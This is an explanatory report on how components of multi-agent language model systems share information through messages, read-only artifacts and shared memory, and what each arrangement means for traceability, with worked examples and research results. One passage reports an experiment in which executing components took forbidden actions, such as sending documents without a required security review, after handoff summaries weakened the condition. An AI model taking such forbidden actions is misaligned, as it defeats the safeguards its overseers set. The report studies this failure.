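# How Multi-Agent Language Model Systems Share Information, and What That Does to Traceability

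## How components built on language models pass information

A multi-agent system is software in which several instances of a language model work on one task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* adds to this definition that each instance runs in its own conversation and ordinary program code coordinates them. One instance might plan a piece of research while others search the web, do calculations or check a draft. Most of the literature calls each of these processes an agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), for example, uses the word for a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. That usage becomes awkward when people ask whether the whole system behaves like one agent, so this report uses two terms. A component is one process that a language model drives within a larger system. A single agent is the whole system, regarded as one actor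 with its own beliefs and aims.

Developers split work in this way mainly because one instance can handle only so much text. On an internal research test, Anthropic found that a lead component running Claude Opus 4, with helpers running Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. However, the company's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then got equivalent results by writing better instructions for one instance. Developers who do split the work must arrange for components to share information, because one may find something that another needs.

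### The context window

A language model takes in information through its context window, which is all the text it can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this covers the developer's instructions, all earlier messages, any documents and images, the descriptions of the available tools and the results those tools return. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's newer models have windows of one million tokens, and its other models have windows of 200,000. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates a million tokens to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

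A language model's answer can draw only on what training stored in its parameters and what is in its context window at that moment. Training cannot supply information specific to the current task, such as a figure that another component looked up a minute ago, so a component can use that information only if a person or program has placed it in the component's context window.

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Anthropic explains that the application sends the whole context window again at every turn. What users experience as memory is a note that the model writes in one conversation and the software inserts at the start of a later one. When a conversation outgrows the window, the application can ask the model for a summary and replace the original with it, which risks losing details within a single component, before any other is involved.

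Even with large context windows, developers need to choose what text to include, because accuracy and recall fall as the amount of text grows, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. They therefore have good reason to keep most of what one component reads out of the other components' windows. Every transfer between components involves selecting part of the first component's output and copying it into the second one's window. The mechanisms for doing this differ in where the text is stored before the second component receives it, and in what can happen to it there.

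### Three channels

*Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), a survey of how software supplies models with context, lists text pasted into the next component's prompt, structured messages with fixed fields, and shared memory as ways to pass information between components. The first two differ in format, but both send the sender's words straight to a receiver. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, instead distinguishes messages from artifacts, which are what tasks produce. These are two of the four objects that the Agentic AI Foundation counts in version 1.0 of the protocol. Combining the two schemes gives three basic channels: the direct message, the artifact and shared memory.

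As an example of a handoff between components, Anthropic describes a customer support system in which one component diagnoses a technical fault and another looks up the customer's order. The order history is more than 2,000 tokens long, and most of it is irrelevant to the fault.

In Anthropic's version, the handoff is a direct message. The lookup component reads the full history in its own context window and extracts a summary. The program then puts one line of 50 to 100 tokens, with the order number, status and purchase date, into the support component's window. If the summary left out that the customer had returned the same product twice, the support component can't find that out without starting another lookup.

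Larger systems need more infrastructure to deliver messages. *BusMA* (2026) describes a central bus that keeps a register of all components and a queue for each. When a component posts a message, the bus checks that the recipient is registered and attaches an identifier, a sequence number and the sender's name. The recipient takes one message from its queue each time it becomes active.

Now suppose the lookup component saves the complete order record as a file and sends the support component only the file's name. The file is an artifact, meaning a self-contained output, such as a report, table or piece of code, that one component produces and others use. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for some kinds of output, with helpers storing their work in an external system and passing "lightweight references" back to the coordinator. The support component can open the file if the fault depends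 on an earlier purchase, and a third component that handles refunds can open it and read the same text.

With shared memory, a component writes information to a common store without addressing it to any particular component. The lookup component writes "status: shipped" there, and the support component reads that entry when it needs it. Google's *Developer's guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* (the Agent Development Kit, Google's toolkit for building such systems) describes a simple case, a document-processing pipeline in which each component writes its output to a shared session state for the next one to read. In the fuller form described in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), every component can read and write the store directly, without a coordinator. If the refund component later changes "shipped" to "returned", the support component will find the new value the next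 time it reads the entry, and the old value is lost unless the store keeps earlier versions. A store whose entries several components can read, overwrite or delete is called shared mutable memory. One long-established form is the blackboard, a shared workspace where components coordinate by posting and reading entries.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from the first channel to the third. In early frameworks, each component had its own memory and exchanged messages with the others, which duplicated and fragmented information. Later frameworks added central stores that all components could access.

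Actual systems mix the channels, so the name of a design is a poor guide to how it behaves. The bus in *BusMA* delivers each message to a single addressee and also adds a copy to a history that the components share. *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey by Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), lists MetaGPT, a system whose components play the roles in a software company, under the blackboard heading because its components post to a central repository. But they post pieces of code, among other things, and code is an artifact by any ordinary definition. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, by Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), observes that most real systems fall between fully shared and fully separate memory, with each component keeping its own working memory and sharing selected artifacts.

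### Who may change it, who may read it, and whether a person can read it

Three properties give a better description, and they vary independently of one another.

The first is whether anyone can change the content after its author has issued it. Every component may be able to edit a file in a shared folder, so storing an artifact as a file does not make it fixed. Nobody can change a read-only artifact once it has been issued, so a correction has to be a new artifact. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, which documents a version of the protocol before 1.0, gives an example. A client asks for a picture of a sailboat, receives it, and then asks for the boat to be red. The finished task cannot restart, so the serving component opens a new task and issues a second picture. Both pictures have the file name "sailboat_image.png", but each has its own identifier, and the first remains unchanged. Under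 the protocol, the client is responsible for tracking which picture is the latest. In the Agent Development Kit, by contrast, the storage service numbers versions automatically whenever a component saves an artifact, according to Google's documentation.

Giving a component read-only access to an artifact does not make the artifact itself read-only. An entry that the analyst may only read can still change if the searcher may rewrite it. Yu and colleagues list questions that current frameworks leave under-specified, including two about a single reader's permissions: whether one component can read another's long-term memory, and whether its access is read-only or read-write.

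The second property is who may read the content. A direct message normally reaches only its addressee, while any component with access to a common store can read the entries in it. But a component might not open everything it is allowed to read, and unopened content does not enter its context window. For example, it might have access to forty files and open only two.

The third property is legibility, meaning whether a person can read the content. People can read text but not embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. *Context Engineering 2.0* notes that this makes a memory built from embeddings hard to inspect or edit. People also can't read internal model state, the numbers a model computes while it reads. Some systems pass this state directly from one component to another. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of such methods, includes only those in which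 the state affects the receiver's computation without first being fully converted to text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, finds that explicit messages are still the dominant form of communication and gives their transparency as one reason.

The following arrangements are all possible, and most pairs of them differ in more than one column.

| Arrangement | Can the content change after issue? | Which components may read it? | Can a person read it? |
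|---|---|---|---|
| Text message to one component | No | The addressee | Yes |
| Read-only artifact in a common folder | No | All | Yes |
| A component's private notes | Yes | Their owner | Yes |
| Shared mutable memory holding text | Yes | All | Yes |
| Shared mutable memory holding embeddings | Yes | All | No |
| Internal model state, sent once to one component | No | The receiver | No |

A researcher might compare a system in which helpers send messages to a coordinator with one in which all components share an editable store. If the second does better, the reason could be that components were able to correct one another's entries or only that each could read what the others had found, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

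### Derivation graphs, traceability and provenance

A derivation graph helps trace information through any of these systems. It is a diagram with an arrow from each input to each output made from it. If a growth rate is calculated from two revenue figures, an arrow runs from each figure to the growth rate. In a system of read-only artifacts, arrows can only run from older items to newer ones, so the graph has no loops. If entries can be overwritten, an entry may be used as an input at noon and receive a new value an hour later. A graph that shows both values as a single point no longer records which one went into the result.

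Some systems keep a graph of this kind while they run. *Context Engineering 2.0* describes two. The Task Memory Engine stores every step with its input, output and status, and records which steps depend on which. MEM1 links each new step to the earlier ones it relied on, so it can later retrieve only the relevant chain. Both systems use the graph to carry out their tasks, but an investigator could also use it to trace which earlier steps a result depended on. In A2A, a client can choose whether to name the earlier task or artifact that a request builds on. If it does not, the serving component has to infer the connection from context.

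Even in a complete graph, an arrow shows only that a component opened an input, or at least had it available. The input may not have affected the component's output. The graph also has no arrow for a supposed fact that came from the model's training.

Traceability is the ability to follow a conclusion back through the steps and inputs that produced it. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of one piece of information: its author, time, sources and changes. People often use the words interchangeably, but a system can have some of one without the other. According to *Context Engineering 2.0*, entries in a shared memory are typically labeled with who added them, when, and what type of data they hold. From this limited provenance, an investigator could learn that the analyst wrote "110%" at five past ten, but not which figures the analyst had used. Conversely, an investigator who has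 the complete text of every component's window may be able to reconstruct the path to a conclusion even if no entry is labeled. When provenance includes sources, an investigator can use them to trace a conclusion, but a single missing source is enough to interrupt the trace, and a false one misdirects it.

### An example: the firm whose revenue "more than doubled"

A system that reports on a firm's growth might have four components. A searcher finds the revenue figures in the firm's accounts, an analyst calculates the growth rate, a writer drafts the report, and a checker then reviews the figures. The accounts show revenue of $2.4 million this year and $2.0 million last year, so the correct growth rate is (2.4 − 2.0) / 2.0, or 20%.

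The searcher transposes two digits and reports $4.2 million. The analyst's context window contains that figure and the earlier $2.0 million, but not the accounts. It computes (4.2 − 2.0) / 2.0 and gets 110%, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong input. The writer receives only the growth rate and writes that revenue "more than doubled". The checker then opens the accounts, finds the misreading and corrects the revenue figure, but nobody reruns the analyst or the writer.

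Two versions of this system can differ only in whether content can change after it is issued. In the first, every output is a read-only artifact, and the checker corrects the figure by issuing a new artifact that names the one it corrects. In the second, the components use a shared store, and the checker overwrites 4.2 with 2.4 but leaves the growth figure unchanged. When a component overwrites an entry in the store, the new value and label replace the old ones. In both versions, all content is plain text that all four components may read, and each item has a label giving its author, the step at which the author wrote it and the items it was made from. Neither version keeps a transcript of the components' windows.

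At the end they contain the following:

| Item | Read-only artifacts | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year before | Artifact 1: $2.0 million (searcher, step 1, from the accounts) | $2.0 million (searcher, step 1, from the accounts) |
| Revenue, this year | Artifact 2: $4.2 million (searcher, step 1, from the accounts) | $2.4 million (checker, step 4, from the accounts) |
| Growth | Artifact 3: 110% (analyst, step 2, from artifacts 1 and 2) | 110% (analyst, step 2, from the two revenue entries) |
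| Sentence in the report | Artifact 4: revenue "more than doubled" (writer, step 3, from artifact 3) | Revenue "more than doubled" (writer, step 3, from the growth entry) |
| Correction | Artifact 5: this year's revenue is $2.4 million, correcting artifact 2 (checker, step 4, from the accounts and artifact 2) | No separate item |

Only the first system keeps the $4.2 million figure, but both reports still include the claim that revenue more than doubled.

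## The case for passing read-only artifacts

In the read-only version of the revenue example, an investigator can open artifact 2 after the run and see the same $4.2 million that the analyst saw. Supporters of read-only artifacts start from this property. Each artifact has one author and its content never changes, so two components that refer to artifact 2 always mean the same figure, and only the searcher could have written it.

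Fixed content also makes checking more useful. A program or another component can compare the searcher's figures with the accounts before the analyst receives them, and the analyst then works from exactly the figures that passed. If the checker in the example had run at this point instead of after the writer, it could have caught the error before a growth rate was calculated.

Developers can also rerun one step on its original input. If the growth rate looks wrong, they can give artifacts 1 and 2 to a different model, or to the same model with new instructions, knowing that any difference in the answer isn't due to a change in the figures. They may need several runs, because Anthropic reports that its components behave differently between runs even with identical prompts.

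Finally, an artifact can deliver a result without the reasoning that led to it. *Separation of Agent Thought Context* (2026), a blog post about building software, calls this rule "documents, not deliberation". One component explores ideas and writes a specification. A second writes code from the specification alone, so it never reads the rejected ideas and can't build one by mistake. A third tests the code without having helped to write it. Similarly, a code reviewer that the software company Cognition described in 2026 starts with a clean context. According to the post, if the second component can't build the program from the specification, the specification is incomplete. The rule would then expose gaps that a shared conversation might hide, though the post offers no data on how often this happens.

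Most of these benefits disappear if later components can edit the file. The analyst may read figures that differ from the ones that passed the check. A rerun may start from different input, and a number that the writer changed may still be attributed to the searcher. Even an editable file keeps the author's rejected ideas out of the reader's context window, because that benefit depends only on what components read.

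### MetaGPT: documents instead of conversation

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) built MetaGPT, an early system based on this reasoning. They compared free conversation between components to the telephone game, in which players distort a message as they pass it along. They modeled their system on a software company instead, and gave each role a fixed output format.

A user might ask for a drawing program. The product manager writes a requirements document with goals, descriptions of what users want and an analysis of competing products. The architect turns this into a design that lists the files, the data structures and how parts of the program call one another. The project manager divides the design into tasks, one for each code file. The engineer writes the code, then writes and runs tests on it. If a test fails, the engineer consults the requirements, the design and the existing code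 and tries again, up to three times. A quality assurance engineer then writes further tests and reviews the code.

In MetaGPT, components publish their documents to a shared message pool. Each component subscribes to the kinds of document relevant to its role and starts work only once it has received everything it depends on. The architect, for example, subscribes mainly to the requirements document. MetaGPT restricts the form of communication, but any component can retrieve anything in the pool.

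MetaGPT restricts writing less than its emphasis on documents suggests. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3* (2026), a blog post on early systems, calls MetaGPT's message pool shared and mutable, though it also says the pool only grows as messages are published. According to the post, however, nothing in MetaGPT would stop two components from overwriting each other's work on the same code file.

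Hong and colleagues reported that MetaGPT, running on GPT-4, solved on the first attempt 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. They compared this with a published score of 67% for GPT-4 alone, but in their own runs GPT-4 alone averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on the prompt and on how they extracted the code from its answers. Without running tests, which added 4.2 points, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone in its best setting. The HumanEval results are therefore little evidence that the documents helped.

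The advantage was larger on whole programs. On seven tasks, Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with ChatDev, a system whose components converse in pairs. MetaGPT's programs scored 3.75 out of 4 for running properly, and ChatDev's scored 2.25. MetaGPT still scored 3.67 without test runs, so testing explains little of that difference. Its programs also needed fewer human corrections, 0.83 on average against 2.5. MetaGPT used more tokens per task (31,255 against 19,292), but it also wrote about three times as much code.

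The documents are a plausible explanation, but the two systems also differ in their roles, instructions and order of work. In separate experiments, Hong and colleagues removed roles from MetaGPT and found that an engineer working alone scored 1.0, while four roles together scored 4.0. They did not test the same roles with conversation in place of documents, which would have isolated the effect of the documents.

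### Anthropic's research system

The main design in Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system relies on messages, although the account is often cited as an example of passing files between components. A lead component plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, in case the window overflows. It then writes instructions for several helpers, which search the web in parallel and return their findings. The lead combines these and decides whether to start more helpers. At the end, a separate component searches the documents for the source of each claim in the report.

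In an appendix of tips, Anthropic advises storing outputs as files and handing back references to them. It also uses the telephone game to explain how findings can lose detail when they pass through the lead agent. Copying long outputs through the lead agent's conversation uses tokens as well. Anthropic recommends files particularly for code, reports and charts. It reports no measurement of what this change achieves and does not say whether later components may edit the files.

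The 90.2% improvement over a single instance is therefore not evidence for artifacts. Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to the amount of text they process. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

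### Checking a handoff against a schema

Developers can automate some of the checking of an artifact with a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields the artifact must contain and the type of value in each. A schema for the searcher's artifact might require a number for each year's revenue, a currency and a page reference to the accounts. If a field is missing or contains a word instead of a number, a program can reject the artifact before the analyst sees it.

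*Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)* (2026) describes such a schema as a contract between components. Its example is a system for writing business proposals. The schema for the research component covers every field the drafting component needs. The software then copies the drafting component's output, field by field, into placeholders in a document template.

*MarkovSim* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for running scientific and engineering simulations. One component produces a specification of the problem, with a text description, figures and data files. A second turns this into a plan with a folder for each step, and a third carries out the plan. A human engineer approves both the specification and the plan. The second and third components each receive the previous component's artifact, but not the messages in which that component worked out its answer. The third component doesn't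 receive the original specification either, so it can't recover a requirement that the second component dropped if the engineer doesn't notice the omission.

A schema also does little to check whether a value is correct. The searcher's $4.2 million would pass because it is a number in the right field. A tighter schema could require the searcher to quote the line in the accounts that contains the figure, and a program could compare the two. But many schemas leave the main content as free text. The example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has separate fields for the sender, the receiver, the time and the kind of message, such as a request or a proposal, and one free-text field for everything else.

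Developers can use a second model to check meaning. In one of the designs that *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compares, a checker reads the handoff and the system's proposed decision, and flags any requirement that the decision violates. The system gets one chance to repair the decision, and if the checker flags the repaired decision too, the system abstains. The checker can't detect violations of requirements missing from the handoff, because it compares the decision only against the handoff.

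### What a handoff leaves out

The main objections to artifacts concern this kind of omission, since an artifact may contain a conclusion without the decisions behind it. Suppose the firm in the example sold a division during the year, and the searcher chose a revenue figure that excludes it. The analyst compares this with a figure for the previous year that includes the division. Both figures are correct, but the growth rate is misleading, and the choice that caused the problem is recorded only in the searcher's context window. Cognition argued in 2025 for sharing full traces, meaning complete records of what components read, wrote and did, because of hidden decisions like this one.

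Summaries can also weaken a statement while still mentioning its subject. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a document that requires a security review first. A reviewing component detected the missing approval, a model wrote a handoff, and an executing component chose an action without seeing the full policy. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. When the handoff stated the condition directly, the executor never took a forbidden action.

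But when the model simulated several rounds of summarizing, 97.2% of handoffs weakened or lost the condition, and the executor took a forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. In one of the paper's examples, the handoff still mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality. Of the summaries that preserved a set of fields, only 27.8% weakened the condition, and none led to a forbidden action. The two versions differed in more than their fields, however. Sun and colleagues also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, so a component that could check the policy itself might do less damage.

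Information gets lost on the way to a helper as well as on the way back. Anthropic's lead component at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper then studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

A single missing name can break a program. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examines 292 programs from a system in which a lead component describes each coding job to a helper in free text. The lead's instructions do not require it to copy the program's exact interface. When a program fails on an interface field, the audit checks whether the lead had the field's name but did not pass it on, never obtained the name, or passed it to the helper, which then made a mistake. A schema with a required interface field could prevent the first kind of failure, but it would not help when the lead never had the name.

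### Whether the sender's reasoning helps

If artifacts omit useful decisions, components should do better when they also receive the sender's trace. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real programming problems. One model started each problem and another took over partway through. The second model always kept the first one's edited files, and it also received either the full trace, a summary of it, or only a note that another component had worked on the task.

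The researchers used a weaker and a stronger model from each of two families, Claude and GPT. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each handoff recovered, where 0% matches the weaker model working alone and 100% matches the stronger one.

| Who takes over | Files and full trace | Files and sender's summary | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger Claude model from weaker | 47% | 60% | 64% |
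| Stronger GPT model from weaker | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Weaker Claude model from stronger | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| Weaker GPT model from stronger | 79% | 72% | 53% |

Leaving out the trace helped the stronger models and hurt the weaker ones. This supports the argument for a clean context when the sender is likely to reason worse than the receiver, and the objection to it when the sender is likely to reason better. For Claude, passing the weaker model's full trace to the stronger one cost $1.61 per problem and solved 69.2% of the problems. Discarding all the weaker model's work, including its files, and starting again with the stronger model would have cost $0.90 per problem and solved 79.2%.

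The experiment varied only what the second model could read. The files remained editable, so the experiment did not test the benefits of preventing changes to an artifact. Ganz and colleagues ran each version only once per problem.

In systems like Anthropic's, weaker helpers report to a stronger lead. If the pattern holds outside coding, the helpers could pass on their results as artifacts without much explanation, but the lead should probably include more of its reasoning in its instructions. Ganz and colleagues studied one model replacing another, though, and delegation may work differently.

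Other experiments suggest that missing context adds work more reliably than it reduces success. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding work at 181 points and had three models take over. When the models received a trace or notes along with the project's files, they processed 42–63% less text than when they received only the files. The effect on how many problems they solved was smaller and varied by model.

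The effect of passing only the artifact also seems to depend on model size. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares five kinds of message in two system designs. When components worked in a fixed sequence, passing only the artifact was competitive for larger models but worked less well for the smaller one.

### Remedies and their costs

Supporters of artifacts can respond to these objections by adding fields for decisions, conditions and unfinished work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested artifacts with similar fields on 739 invented tasks that one model began and another continued. GPT-4.1 condensed the history into either a prose summary or a structured record of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work, and the summary could be no longer than the record. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 42.8% of tasks with the prose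 summary, 52.1% with the structured record and 57.9% with the full history. All six models tested did better with the full history than with the record, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

A structured record therefore recovers only some of what a summary loses. Its advantage also depended on the scoring. Li and colleagues compared the record with an equally long extract from the end of the history, and each of the six models met all the requirements more often with the record. When the scoring also required models to report the right order status, five of the six did worse with the record, although for four of those five, the difference was within the margin of error.

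Restoring a few well-chosen fields to a handoff can have a large effect. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened a condition for acting, with and without the lost information. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero when they restored four fields: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. They could attribute the change to those fields because the rest of each handoff stayed the same. Supporters claim the same advantage for rerunning a step on fixed input. But Sun and colleagues knew which fields mattered, whereas a developer has to predict them. A schema for revenue figures, for example, might have no field for a division that the firm sold.

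Another reply is to link each artifact to its author's full trace, for readers to consult when needed. The trace preserves decisions that nobody thought to include in the artifact. People can use the links too. Anthropic's developers couldn't see why components were missing obvious information until they added full tracing. Many systems would need new infrastructure for this. *VST* (2026) observes that they commonly check the format of single handoffs but lack a replayable record of the whole exchange. A component that opens a trace also fills its context window with the material that the artifact was supposed to keep out. In the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, each step that the stronger Claude model took after a handoff cost 2.2 times as much with the full trace as with the sender's summary.

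A component can also request missing information and receive a new artifact in reply. This keeps the first artifact short, but every request takes time and tokens. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead had to wait for a whole group of helpers to finish before continuing, and couldn't redirect them while they worked. In the system that *AppSci-Bench* examines, each call to the coding helper starts a new conversation, so the helper still has its files but not its earlier reasoning. A component also has to detect a gap before it can request what is missing. For example, an analyst who receives two ordinary-looking revenue figures has no reason to ask whether one of them excludes a division.

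## The case for shared mutable memory

If the searcher notes in a shared store that its revenue figure excludes the division the firm sold, the analyst, the writer and the checker can all read the note without asking for it or being sent it. Supporters of shared memory value this because the component that writes an entry often can't predict which others will need it. They also want components to revise one another's entries as evidence arrives, so that the store holds the system's best current answer. Sharing information requires only that many components can read the store, but revision also requires that several can change the same entries, and there is less evidence for allowing that.

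### Hearsay-II

The design dates from speech recognition research in the 1970s. In 1971, the US defense research agency DARPA set the goal of building a system by 1976 that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, a tutorial by Erman and Lesser, reports that Carnegie-Mellon University's first system, Hearsay-I, handled fewer than 100 words. Its successor, Hearsay-II, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts.

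*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) illustrates the difficulty with the phrase "tell Bob rings". If a listener can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", the phrase has four possible readings. The sound alone may not settle which is right, so the system needs to combine it with knowledge of vocabulary and grammar.

Hearsay-II divided this work among about a dozen independent programs called knowledge sources. One turned segments of sound into possible syllables, another turned syllables into possible words, and others joined words into phrases or predicted the next word. They wrote their hypotheses on a shared blackboard instead of calling one another. Each hypothesis had a position in the sentence and a credibility rating. Any knowledge source could modify a hypothesis that another had written.

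A monitoring program checked the blackboard for changes. When a new syllable appeared, for example, it queued the word-finding program. A scheduler estimated how much each waiting action would help to understand the sentence and ran the most promising one, so the order of work could depend on what the system had found so far. But the developers went back to a fixed order at the lowest levels, because the credibility ratings there were too unreliable to guide the choice.

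The blackboard also linked each hypothesis to the ones that had suggested it. When a knowledge source changed a partial result, the change spread to every larger hypothesis that contained it. In the revenue example, a similar mechanism could have updated the growth rate after the checker corrected the revenue figure. The labels there show which entries depend on which, but no program acts on them.

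Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% of 23 new sentences from one speaker. In a separate test, Erman and colleagues found an error rate of 29% when the scheduler ran the most promising actions first and 48% when the system ran actions in no particular order, which also took more than twice as long. But another Carnegie-Mellon system, HARPY, was faster and more accurate on the same test material. Before it heard any speech, HARPY compiled every sentence the grammar allowed into one large network, then searched it for the best match. Erman and colleagues considered this an excellent design for a small, rigid language, but expected the blackboard to cope better with tasks that need more varied knowledge.

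Even in Hearsay-II, most programs kept their intermediate results in private data structures suited to their own tasks. When the developers tried to move this work to the blackboard, it either failed or became intolerably slow.

Edwards-Alexander (2026), in *An Accidental Blackboard*, credits David Gelernter and others with developing the blackboard into a more formal concept, the tuple space, in 1986. A tuple is a record with a minimum structure and any number of extra fields. A program that has solved part of a problem labels its solution and puts it in the space, where any other program can find and use it without knowing which program wrote it.

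### A blackboard for language models

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, replaced the knowledge sources with components. For each question, their system, LbMAS, generates one to three experts in relevant subjects, who join five permanent components: a planner, a critic, a decider, a conflict-resolver and a cleaner. None has its own memory, and they communicate only through the blackboard, whereas MetaGPT's message pool supplements its agents' own memories.

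The system works in rounds. A control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the blackboard and a description of each component, then selects the components to act. Each selected component receives the whole blackboard in its prompt and posts a message. In the published algorithm they act one after another, so the critic can respond to what an expert posted earlier in the same round. The decider, if selected, either gives a final answer or waits for more information. If there is no answer after four rounds, every component proposes one, and the system picks the proposal most similar to the rest.

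The blackboard has a public space, which all components read, and private spaces for discussions among a few of them. If two experts post contradictory answers, the conflict-resolver names the experts and quotes their messages. The two can then debate in a private space before each posts a new message in the public space. The cleaner identifies useless or redundant messages, which the system then removes. LbMAS therefore allows less rewriting than the term "shared memory" suggests, because most components only add messages and only the cleaner selects messages for deletion.

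Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions about general knowledge, science, dates and mathematics. Its components ran on a random mixture of two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. LbMAS averaged 81.7%, compared with 80.6% for Chateval, the best of three systems with a fixed discussion procedure, and 80.1% for one instance of Qwen instructed to reason step by step. The gain was larger on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where LbMAS scored 54.0%, Chateval 51.3% and Qwen alone 44.9%. On MATH, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen alone beat LbMAS with 76.4%, but LbMAS reached 78.6% when all of its components ran on Qwen.

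Han and Zhang also counted tokens on MATH. Three of the rival systems first use training examples to search for a good way to organize the work, and the table lists the tokens used in that search separately.

| System | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens for the search | Tokens for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LbMAS | 72.6% | None | 4.7 million |
| Chateval | 70.2% | None | 5.5 million |
| MultiPersona | 65.8% | None | 2.2 million |
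| Exchange-of-Thought | 60.4% | None | 8.3 million |
| MaAS | 70.8% | 6.9 million | 6.2 million |
| AFlow | 69.3% | 14.6 million | 2.1 million |
| GPTSwarm | 67.3% | 2.4 million | 3.0 million |

LbMAS has the second-lowest total. But AFlow's search only has to be run once, and after that AFlow used less than half as many tokens as LbMAS to answer the same questions. With enough similar questions, AFlow would therefore use fewer tokens in total than LbMAS.

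Much of the saving in tokens comes from the control unit, which chooses which components act. When Han and Zhang removed it and let the components decide for themselves whether to respond, the system used about three to four and a half times as many tokens, while accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, choosing which components acted had improved the answers.

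These experiments do not show how much the shared store itself contributed, because LbMAS differs from its rivals in its roles, its selection of components and its rounds of criticism, as well as in what the components can read. Han and Zhang list comparing shared memory with separate memories as future work.

### Requests that any component may answer

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a blackboard for the narrower purpose of answering questions whose data are somewhere in a large, loosely organized collection of files. The system first sorts the files into groups, by default using only their names, and gives each group to a helper, which studies how its files are structured. Another helper searches the web.

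When the main component needs data, it posts a request describing the kind of file or column it needs, without naming a recipient. Each helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, each with file locations, code to load the data and advice on preparing it. Together, their replies covered every file the question required. The main component can then run code or post more requests, up to a limit of ten actions, before it submits a program that computes the answer.

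For comparison, Salemi and colleagues built a version in which the main component assigns tasks to the same helpers by name. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blackboard version averaged 28.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 24.0% for the version with assigned tasks. A system that retrieved the five files that looked most relevant to each question scored 18.5%. The blackboard version also had the highest average with each of the other three models tested. Its relative improvement over the best alternative ranged from 13% to 57%, but the 57% came from the weakest model, whose score rose from 5.0% to 7.9%.

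The advantage tended to be greater in larger collections. On astronomy questions, which drew on 1,556 files, the score with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 18.0%. Salemi and colleagues attribute such gains to the helpers, which have better information about their own files than a coordinator can. They also measured how well each system identified the right files with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and irrelevant files. The average rose from 0.513 with assigned tasks to 0.561 with the blackboard, although the score on legal questions fell from 0.450 to 0.304.

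On a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard version cost 1.8 times as much as the version with assigned tasks. The blackboard version sends every request to every helper, so some of the improvement may come from consulting more of them. This is plausible because Anthropic found that token use accounted for most of the variation in one of its own tests.

Whatever the cause, the result does not support letting components rewrite one another's work. Salemi and colleagues wanted to keep the helpers from influencing one another, so the helpers put their replies on a separate board that only the main component can read. The design changed only who could read a request and who decided to answer it.

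### Reading everything, with one writer

Cognition's June 2025 argument for wide reading access has the same limit. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) imagines a system building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A coordinator asks one helper for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first helper misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. A final component then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

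The coordinator could forward the user's original request to both helpers. Yan objects that in a real product, the request is usually one message in a longer conversation, and the coordinator may have consulted several tools before dividing the work. Any detail from the conversation or the tool results could affect what the task means. He therefore recommends sharing full traces instead of individual messages.

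But complete traces of earlier work don't solve the problem either if the helpers work at the same time. Both may now interpret the game correctly and still choose different visual styles, because neither can see the other's work in progress. Yan attributes this to the implicit decisions that actions carry. A helper that draws a bird in a certain style makes a decision that affects the whole game, without stating it anywhere another component could read it.

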